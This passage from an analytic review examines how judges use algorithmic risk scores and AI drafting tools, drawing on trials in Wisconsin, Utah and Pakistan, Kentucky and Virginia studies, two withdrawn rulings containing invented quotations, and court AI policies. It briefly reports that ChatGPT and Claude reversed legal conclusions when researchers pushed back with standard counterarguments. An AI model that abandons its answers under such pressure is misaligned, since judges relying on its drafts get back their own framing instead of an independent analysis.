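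Green also worries that these rules make matters worse by providing false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Recent evidence supports the concern about reassurance. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who considered machine decisions less fair than human ones. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed this gap overall, even when the review was minimal. A court could therefore appear fair even if the judge hardly looked at the file.

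In the most direct reply, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on risk tools, and they note that judges often override them. Frequent overrides are good evidence against the claim that judges will simply obey, but they do not show that judges override the right recommendations. If a tool were right 70% of the time and a judge rejected 30% of its recommendations at random, the judge's decisions would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This judge would look independent but would be less accurate than either the tool or the judge in the earlier example.

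Much of the research involved students or people recruited online, but expertise does not seem to be a dependable safeguard. The Greek teachers missed errors in work they were qualified to grade, and Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing that an AI had misclassified patients.

Another reply is that judges without algorithms also rely on advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from the 1970s by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni, who found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Removing a risk score from such a court would leave the judge deferring to the prosecutor. A fair comparison would therefore be between judges who use the tool and judges who rely on other people's advice. Those using the tool might make better decisions even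 if they rarely caught its mistakes.

These replies are stronger against Green's pessimism about judges than against the proposed remedy. Green would allow algorithms to assist people's decisions, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves those decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool. This would be slow, and evidence about how judges use a tool is hard to collect before any judge has used it. But a court could get some of that evidence by giving its judges practice files with planted errors before they use the tool in real cases.

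## What judges do when they are given a risk score

Researchers can use practice files to measure whether judges catch errors, but they need real cases to measure how much a score changes who goes to jail. The best evidence comes from courts that gave judges a score in some cases and withheld it in others. Other researchers have compared decisions before and after a state introduced a tool, or interviewed the judges who receive the scores.

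### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA is advisory. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the judge "may accept or modify or ignore" its recommendation. Court commissioners, who conduct the first hearing after an arrest, made the decisions rather than judges. They chose between a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) timed a typical hearing at three to seven minutes in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*.

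From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but printed it for the commissioner only when the case number was even. Case numbers followed the order of arrival, so nobody could steer a defendant into one group. Because every case had a PSA recommendation, researchers could also count how often commissioners who had not seen it made the decision it recommended.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when they saw it and in 659 of 943 (69.9%) when they did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that judges in the treatment group followed the PSA 70% of the time, but that is the control group's rate.

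Showing judges the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Under Raji and Liu's simple model, which assumes that nobody reacts against the tool, responsiveness (the share of decisions the PSA changed, out of those it could have changed) was 0.056 / 0.301, or about 0.19.

Commissioners granted 705 signature bonds in each group. The effect appears only when the cases are separated by the PSA's recommendation.

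| PSA recommendation | Cash bail, PSA not shown | Cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Lenient recommendations made commissioners slightly more lenient, harsh ones made them harsher, and the two changes cancelled out. The PSA may also have shifted decisions in opposite directions for women and men. With the PSA, 84% of women got signature bonds, compared with 79% without it. For men, the shares were 72% and 74%. Imai and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive because few of the defendants were women.

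The effect was larger for people with high scores. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for the whole trial. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, as the invented car thief Reed does, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no PSA, compared with 45% when the commissioner had one. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less, which is still a serious change for anybody who doesn't have $500.

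Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from one commissioner to another when commissioners had the printout, and they describe this change as strong. The PSA may have corrected arbitrary differences between commissioners, or seeing the same number may have led them towards the same answer.

Some of the influence was probably concentrated in borderline cases. Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with" the PSA, which meant a signature bond. This may have been reasonable, because even a weak predictor is better than chance at breaking a tie when a commissioner finds the arguments evenly balanced.

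The tool had more force in setting supervision levels, which the bail figures don't cover. Commissioners decided whether to refer a defendant to the county's pretrial services office, but they rarely specified a level of supervision. When they didn't, Greiner and colleagues explain, the office automatically applied the tool's recommended level if the case was in the PSA group, and otherwise chose a level itself. In the PSA group, the tool's advisory recommendation therefore took effect unless the commissioner set a level.

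### What the null result can and cannot show

People often describe the trial as a null result, which is true of the accuracy of decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest without it. The second kind can't be observed directly, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

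Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would come to court on a signature bond. If commissioners with the PSA give signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must be requiring cash bail from correspondingly more of them.

In the first published data, 218 of 943 people without the PSA got a signature bond and missed court, compared with 221 of 948 with it, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Another 487 without the PSA and 484 with it got a signature bond and came to court, a fall of 0.6 points, which implies that unnecessary cash bail rose by 0.6 points. Total mistakes therefore rose by about 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' records, and found no significant change in mistakes about missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests.

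This is reasonable evidence that the PSA did not transform decisions in Dane County, but much weaker evidence that it did not improve their accuracy. If every extra match had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way. Adjusting for defendants' records should narrow that margin somewhat, but when a tool changes so few decisions, even a large benefit from those changes would have been hard to detect in a trial of this size. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered", which seems fair only for larger effects.

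The full trial, which had more cases, also found no significant difference in defendants' outcomes. Police arrested 28% of people in the PSA group for a new offense before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the PSA changed six decisions in 100, and only one in 20 of those changes affected what the defendant did, the tool would alter behaviour in about three cases in 1,000, which is too few for any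 practical trial to detect.

The null result for defendants' behaviour is therefore little evidence of whether commissioners deferred to the PSA. If bail itself made so little difference, they could have followed the PSA in every case without much effect on missed hearings. Two non-null results are more relevant to the tool's practical force, the 5.6-point rise in agreement and the 13-point fall in signature bonds at a score of 5.

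The trial's design may also have hidden some of the PSA's influence. A person arrested twice could be in the PSA group for one case and the control group for the other, and a commissioner who remembered the first printout could guess what the second would have contained. To limit this problem, the main analyses use only each person's first case. But commissioners might still have applied what they learned from the PSA to other people's cases without it, a concern Raji and Liu raised.

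### A second trial, in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review does not cover. The trial included 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The file contained the charges and a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest, and judges could search for a criminal record online. The researchers randomised by defendant instead of by case, so no defendant could be in both groups.

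The table compares the two trials. The Utah rates of agreement follow from the shares that Imai and colleagues published.

| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail required | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Agreement rose by about six points in both places, but the total number of releases changed only in Utah, probably because the judges started from different positions. Dane County's commissioners were generally more lenient than the PSA, and they moved in both directions. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. In those cases, judges agreed 20% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 28% of the time after seeing it. When the PSA recommended something stricter, seeing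 the recommendation made almost no difference.

The same tool can therefore leave release rates unchanged in one court and raise them in another, even when it increases agreement by about the same amount in both. Its influence, as a share of the decisions it could have changed, was smaller in Utah, at about 0.10 compared with 0.19. This is a little surprising, because one might expect a judge working alone from a thin file to rely more on a score than a commissioner listening to two lawyers.

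Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues found that decisions made with the PSA looked better the more weight they gave to the harm of bail, and that at some weights the data were inconclusive. The trial also left out people whose out-of-state records the software could not read. "Release" in these figures means only that the judge did not require cash, since another case or an immigration hold could still keep someone in jail.

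### Kentucky and the cost of a visible mistake

Kentucky gave its tool more formal force with a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. A judge who wanted to set money bail for them had to give a reason, though in practice a brief one was enough. The law was therefore somewhere between advisory and presumptive.

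In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using records from before and after it took effect. Judges sharply changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. One likely reason is that people who can afford money bail go home whether or not the judge requires it. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits, although the law had not changed.

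Because the change faded, a study that stopped after a few months would have found that the tool had much more influence. But the comparison has the same weakness as the one before and after *Booker*. The law took effect across the state at once and changed other parts of criminal justice at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the initial change the risk assessment caused.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score. It compares Kentucky cases in which judges received a lenient recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Judges were considerably more lenient in borderline cases when they had the recommendation. Albright attributes this to reputational cover, meaning that a mistake does less harm to a judge's reputation if the judge followed a recommendation.

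An invented example shows how that could work. A judge gives a weight of 1 to jailing someone unnecessarily and a weight of 4 to releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, partly because the newspapers will report the crime. With those weights, the judge should jail anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the tool recommends release, the judge expects less blame for a later crime, so the second weight falls to 3 and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The judge will then release a defendant with a 22% risk, even though the judge's estimate of that risk has not changed.

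This kind of influence may even be desirable. Judges have a reason to be too harsh, because people notice when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely notice when a defendant is detained unnecessarily. Kentucky elects its judges, which may strengthen that incentive. But the same mechanism would also protect a judge from blame for following a bad recommendation.

In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for black defendants rated moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same rating. Defendants with the same rating can therefore have different outcomes, depending on when judges choose to follow the default.

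### Virginia's cutoff

Virginia added a risk score to its advisory sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For certain nonviolent offences, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for defendants with low scores, but judges could reject the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured how judges used the score.

The first method compares defendants whose scores fall just on either side of the cutoff. They are almost the same, except that only those in the low-risk group get a recommendation for diversion, so a clear difference in their sentences would suggest that the recommendation influenced judges. Defendants just inside the low-risk group were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people for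 whom the tool recommended it.

The method gives convincing estimates for people near the cutoff but none for anyone else. It also compares one recommendation with another, not with having no tool. To measure the effect of having the tool, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentences for eligible offences with changes for offences the tool did not cover. Overall, the tool had almost no effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this change reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

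Age explains much of the gap between what the tool recommended and what judges did. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for mercy.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
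| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

By overriding the recommendations, judges prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase in young people's incarceration. The disagreement was more about blame than prediction, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think the 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. The last column comes from a simulation that assumes nothing else, such as prosecutors' charges, would have changed.

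Other overrides are harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparity, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Racial disparity did increase in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

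Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offences that could raise the top of the recommended sentencing range but not lower it. As its designers intended, offenders who scored just above the cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Yet average sentences for sex offences fell after the score was introduced.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency they already favoured, and Albright makes a similar argument about Kentucky. In interviews, many Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The explanation is plausible but speculative, because the data included relatively few sex offenders and judges might instead have concluded that people with low scores were less dangerous than they had thought.

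### Judges who hardly use the score

Brandon Garrett and John Monahan also studied Virginia in *Judging Risk* and found that judges varied widely in how they used the same tool. Some relied on it regularly, while others gave it little weight. The state gave judges a score and a recommendation but did little to establish a common understanding of how to use them.

A judge may refuse to divert a low-risk defendant for reasons other than distrust of the tool. In a related survey, a large majority of Virginia judges said that their area did not have enough alternatives to prison. If the nearest drug treatment programme is full, a judge who agrees with a recommendation to send someone there still cannot follow it, and court statistics would record the decision as an override.

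Pennsylvania is the clearest case of judges ignoring an advisory tool. Dasha Pruss, who conducted the interviews for *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that this resulted from organisational decisions by the courts and the state's sentencing commission rather than from dislike of algorithms.

After years of public opposition, the commission had weakened the instrument so that it mainly flagged when judges should seek more information about a defendant, usually in a presentence report. This advice was redundant in counties where judges routinely ordered those reports, and it went against local custom in counties where they rarely did. Information about the tool also reached judges unreliably, so some had little idea what it was for. With only 23 interviews, not all of them with judges, the study cannot show how common each problem was. Judges may also understate how much a number affects them,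 though advice to order a report they have already ordered could hardly influence them.

### Modest on average

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the Dane County trial, how often judges override the scores, and the declining use of Virginia's scores. The first conclusion is fairly well supported. The Utah trial, which they did not include, produced a similar increase in agreement.

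The older evidence is less consistent than the word "modest" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, who pooled 22 observational studies and estimated an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts or agencies adopted a tool. The review describes the reductions as small, but that ratio would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. The better reason to discount the estimate is that Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, often because agencies introduce a tool as part of a wider effort to lock up fewer people. The randomised trials, which avoid that problem, found smaller changes.

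The conclusion about over-reliance is less certain because none of these studies was designed to detect it. Court records show whether a judge agreed with a recommendation, but they seldom show whether the file contained a good reason to reject it. Judges who often override a tool because of a defendant's youth or the seriousness of the charge may still never check the score for errors.

Averages also hide differences between judges. Utah's responsiveness of about 0.10 could mean that every judge follows the PSA in a tenth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. It could also mean that one judge in ten always follows it and the rest never do. In that case, the tool would effectively decide the case for anyone who came before one of the judges who always follow it.

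Some judges probably ignore risk scores, while others use them selectively. Virginia's judges clearly differed in how they used the scores. In Dane County, Greiner and colleagues learned that few of the circuit judges who later reviewed bail looked at the PSA printout. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, paid attention to the two main scores and the criminal history behind them. He gave little weight to the recommendation or to the violence flag, because he did not know how the flag was calculated. McNamara used the tool carefully, but a statewide average would not distinguish judges like him from judges who were indifferent to it.

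Finding the judges who defer too much is difficult, however. A judge with only 20 cases near a cutoff may seem very responsive to the score because of a few unusual defendants. If researchers select the most responsive judges from such data, they will include some who seem responsive only by chance, and will overestimate how responsive the group is. To estimate individual judges' responsiveness reliably, researchers would need many more cases per judge, or a trial that randomised each judge's access to the tool and reported results for each judge.

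The kind of tool may matter even more than the kind of judge. Nearly all the good studies concern short checklists used in American courts, mostly for bail decisions. The PSA printout lists the nine factors and the events behind them, so a judge can check it against the record in a few minutes. Its predictions are also weak, and judges may have learned from experience that they could safely ignore it. Judges might defer more to a more accurate tool, but they might also defer too much to one that was harder to check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that studies of other tools and countries could change their conclusions, and they excluded research on software that generates legal documents. A complete draft ruling may be harder for a judge to put aside than a score because it also supplies the reasons.

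## AI that drafts the judge's ruling

A draft ruling includes selected facts and precedents as well as the reasons for a decision, so the judge reviews a finished argument instead of building one.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts the sentencing decision for Marsh, the invented bank robber, and proposes 64 months, the middle of the guideline range. The draft describes the pistol and the earlier jail term and applies the right guideline, but it leaves out that Marsh is raising two children alone. A judge who starts from the draft could check every sentence, find them all true, and still not learn about the children. With only the range, the judge would have to search the file for reasons and would probably find out about them.

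| Error in the draft | How the judge could find it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Look up the citation |
| A real case, wrongly described | Read the case |
| A fact with no support in the record | Search the record |
| A weak step between two correct statements | Work through the reasoning again |
| A missing fact or argument | Read the whole file without knowing what to look for |

Citation-checking software helps with the first error and some cases of the second. A missing fact can matter far more to Marsh than a false citation, but a judge who searches thoroughly for missing facts does much of the work that the draft was supposed to save.

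### How far it resembles a law clerk's draft

American judges have long worked from other people's drafts. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, the former federal judge Shira Scheindlin describes the usual method. The judge discusses each issue with a law clerk, a lawyer on the judge's staff, so the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. The clerk then writes a first draft, which the judge reviews carefully and often edits heavily. Scheindlin says trial judges have too many cases to write every first draft themselves.

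An AI assistant can fit into the same routine. If the judge has already chosen 50 months because of Marsh's children and asks for a draft explaining that decision, the assistant does much the same job as a clerk. The comparison fails when the judge asks for a draft before reaching a view, because the assistant then gives the first answer.

A clerk can explain why a draft leaves out an argument, and can be fired for careless work. An AI assistant's explanation is also generated text, and may have little to do with how it produced the draft. Clerks make mistakes too, but Scheindlin had never heard of a judge or clerk inventing a case name or a quotation. Clerks who work for different judges also tend to make different mistakes, whereas a model used across a whole court system can repeat the same one. An appeals court that uses the same model might not notice it.

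### Two orders that judges withdrew

Clerks also use AI, so relying on clerks is not really an alternative to relying on AI. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey published an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations. Neals withdrew it in July after a lawyer for the company listed the errors. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which broke a chambers policy that he had given staff only orally.

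On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the state's lawyers complained that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the court file.

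Both judges said that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking tools, but that staff had published an early draft that skipped this process. Neither said whether he had read the draft before publication, so it is unclear whether the judges overlooked the errors or never had a chance to see them. In both cases, the losing side's lawyers found the errors.

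Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August with the same outcome. Perhaps the false material did not affect the decision, but a judge who has announced a result may also be reluctant to change it.

Neals has since put his chambers' ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print the cited cases and attach them to the final version. The printing may help more than the second clerk, because adding a second person did not reduce automation errors in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator study. Neither measure is likely to reveal a missing argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* predicts that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will not make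 these checks, and advises litigants to look for invented material in any ruling against them.

### The Pakistan trial

Two bad orders are too few to show how often such errors occur. The largest study of judges using generative AI is a trial in Pakistan by Mehmood and colleagues. They worked with the country's judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT, which combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of 129,235 judgments and statutes. When a judge types a question, the software searches the library by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages, which the answer cites in footnotes.

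The trial covered 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Mehmood and colleagues assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra prompts per judge, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 25 |
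| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with exercises in research, summarising and drafting. It warned judges about bias and invented citations, described open legal questions as a risky use, and told judges to check answers against the sources. Compared with judges who had access but took only the general course, judges who took the targeted course devoted a smaller share of their use to open legal questions and a larger share to editing or summarising text.

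Nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up, as a judge might ask of a clerk. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge. At that rate, a judge who typed 212 prompts would have made about 40 such requests. The logs do not establish what the judge did with the answers.

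### More cases, and about as many appeals

The trial's best-known result is a 6.3% rise in resolved cases, but this figure does not come from comparing the three groups. Pakistan's case counts are by district and year, and the latest covered 2024, before the general-training and control groups began their courses. Mehmood and colleagues instead compared districts before and after the first targeted course in March 2024, according to the share of judges assigned to it. They estimated that moving from a share of zero to 100% would add 9,239 resolved cases a year. In the median district the share was about 20%, which gives

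0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases,

or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201.

The effect is surprisingly large. If the judges on the course were the only ones who sped up, each would have to resolve about 32% more cases (6.3 / 20), or roughly 36 more a month, since the average judge in the trial decided 115. But judges with targeted training typed only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, which is fewer than one per extra case. One good template might speed up dozens of routine orders, and judges may have passed on what they learned. Something else could also have improved in the same districts, because the trial randomized which volunteers got the assistant but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with more and fewer trained judges had followed similar trends before 2024, which makes another cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

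The appeal rate did not rise with the extra output. On average, there were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate fell by less than 1% in a district with median exposure. That fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so the rate probably stayed about the same. These were appeals to other judges within the district courts. Reversals by the High Courts will take years to appear in the data.

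A steady appeal rate is only limited evidence that the decisions were right. About 98% of resolved cases led to no appeal, and a litigant who cannot afford to appeal may have to accept an error. A better-written judgment could also discourage an appeal that would have succeeded.

Mehmood and colleagues also had an AI model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other. But the analysis covered only 259 judges, and the difference was only borderline significant. Measures of length and readability hardly changed.

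The trial did not test whether judges deferred to wrong advice. It measured use, output, appeals and features of the writing, but never gave judges a draft with a known error. A judge who accepted every answer without checking could have contributed as much to the rise in resolved cases as a careful one.

### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

Whether deference would be harmful depends partly on how good the drafts are. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran took two experiments that had been run on US federal judges and repeated them with language models. Both experiments used invented or altered cases, so there was an expected legal answer.

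*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 judges, an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The experiment varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, for example by expressing regret. When the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, as did about 91% of law students but only 40% of judges. Three of the 31 judges also gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

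*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute. A passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law caps such compensation at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given the case to 61 federal judges, who chose the expected law 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs.

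Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. It was right every time the case was in a South Dakota court and wrong every time it was in a Wyoming court. Wyoming courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, here supposedly the state where both people lived. If all of Wyoming's judges had adopted GPT-4.1's drafts, they would have made the same mistake in every such case, which is very unlikely to happen with clerks.

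### Does that make them better judges?

The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage over the judges. South Dakota's test lets a judge weigh several connections with each state, so Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. Averaged over the versions of the case, the judges chose the expected law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's clear rule and about 45% of the time under South Dakota's looser test. The gap between judges and GPT-5 was therefore about 23 points on the clear rule, instead of 48. That gap is still substantial, although the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerk.

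Some judges may also have avoided the cap because they thought it unjust. The judges chose Nebraska law 69% of the time, when the expected share was 54%. Legal realists, who believe that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, can defend this as preventing bad outcomes. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment, but it did so because the cap violated the right to a jury trial. Formalists would answer that the defendant was entitled to the law as it stood, and that judges who disliked the cap had no authority to avoid it.

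Posner and Saran side with the judges in the war crimes case. They argue that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so anyone who thinks it is a better judge than the professionals must think the students are too. This is not quite convincing, because students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at ignoring a defendant's likeable qualities. The realist defence is also weaker when judges conceal what moved them. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so an appeals court could not have reviewed its influence.

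Hidden influences are a problem with AI drafts too. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction, but now justified the result by appealing to justice and the realities of war. A judge who reviews such a draft can assess whether the argument is sound, but shouldn't assume that the argument produced the result.

### The choices a model's user still makes

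In other cases, the user's instructions change the outcome. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. When given no instructions about method, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to use originalism, which looks to the Constitution's original meaning, both rejected the same precedents. When the researchers replied with standard counterarguments, both models reversed their answers.

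The two models also disagreed about the Third Amendment, which forbids housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT answered that it would not stop a state governor from moving into somebody's house, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered that it would, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Neither reading is absurd, but a judge who consulted only one model might not realise that another reading was possible.

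Coan and Surden conclude that AI moves contested judgements around without removing them, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". Someone still has to choose the model, the wording of the question and the method of interpretation. The models they tested are now old, and GPT-5's perfect consistency in the car accident case suggests that newer ones may be less easily swayed, at least where the law is fairly clear. But the argument applies to consistent models too, because even if a model always gave the same originalist answer, someone would still have to decide whether the judge should be an originalist.

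Someone other than the judge may make these choices. JudgeGPT has standing instructions that users cannot see or edit, and its search software selects the ten passages that reach the model. The local committees that write release matrices for the PSA have similar influence, but they publish their tables. A judge can regain some of the choice by asking for the best draft for each side, which is close to Coan and Surden's suggestion that AI serve as a sounding board.

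### What court rules allow

Most court guidance distinguishes between helping a judge and deciding for one. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, which a task force issued on 31 July 2025, permits judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI. As the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarises it, the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Users should verify all AI output and remain accountable for the work. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but the decision is theirs. The guidance also encourages each court to define which tasks its approved tools may be used for.

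These are recommendations, and practice varies. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas explained that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. Individual judges also set rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of federal judges, found that one in three permitted AI in their chambers and one in four had no official policy.

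Two judges in the same building can therefore permit different tasks. Neals bars generative AI from both research and drafting for opinions and orders, although staff may use ordinary research tools with some AI built in. More permissive guidelines by five judges and a computer scientist, described in the ABA Journal, allow AI for legal research, routine orders and summaries of evidence and briefs, while the judge keeps the "fundamental judicial responsibilities". Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

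New York's state courts have gone beyond recommendations and adopted an interim policy on AI use. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025), it covers judges and other staff whenever they use a court-owned device or do court work on any other device. The policy states that generative AI can be useful for drafting and for summarising long documents, but may produce false or biased output. Pakistan's Supreme Court also requires human oversight and tells judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references.

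A rule that allows AI to draft rulings but not decide cases is hard to apply. A judge who asks for "a draft order" may want help wording a settled decision or may not have decided yet, and the request looks the same either way. The categories that Mehmood and colleagues used for their chat logs suggest a clearer rule, based on whether the judge had reached a conclusion before requesting the text. A court could require the judge to write a short, dated note of the intended outcome and main reasons before anyone generates a draft, much as Bennett proposed for sentencing ranges. The note would take a few minutes in a simple case. In hard cases, judges sometimes discover while writing that their first view was wrong, so they would need to be free to depart from the note and explain why.

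## When the law treats the judge as the decision-maker

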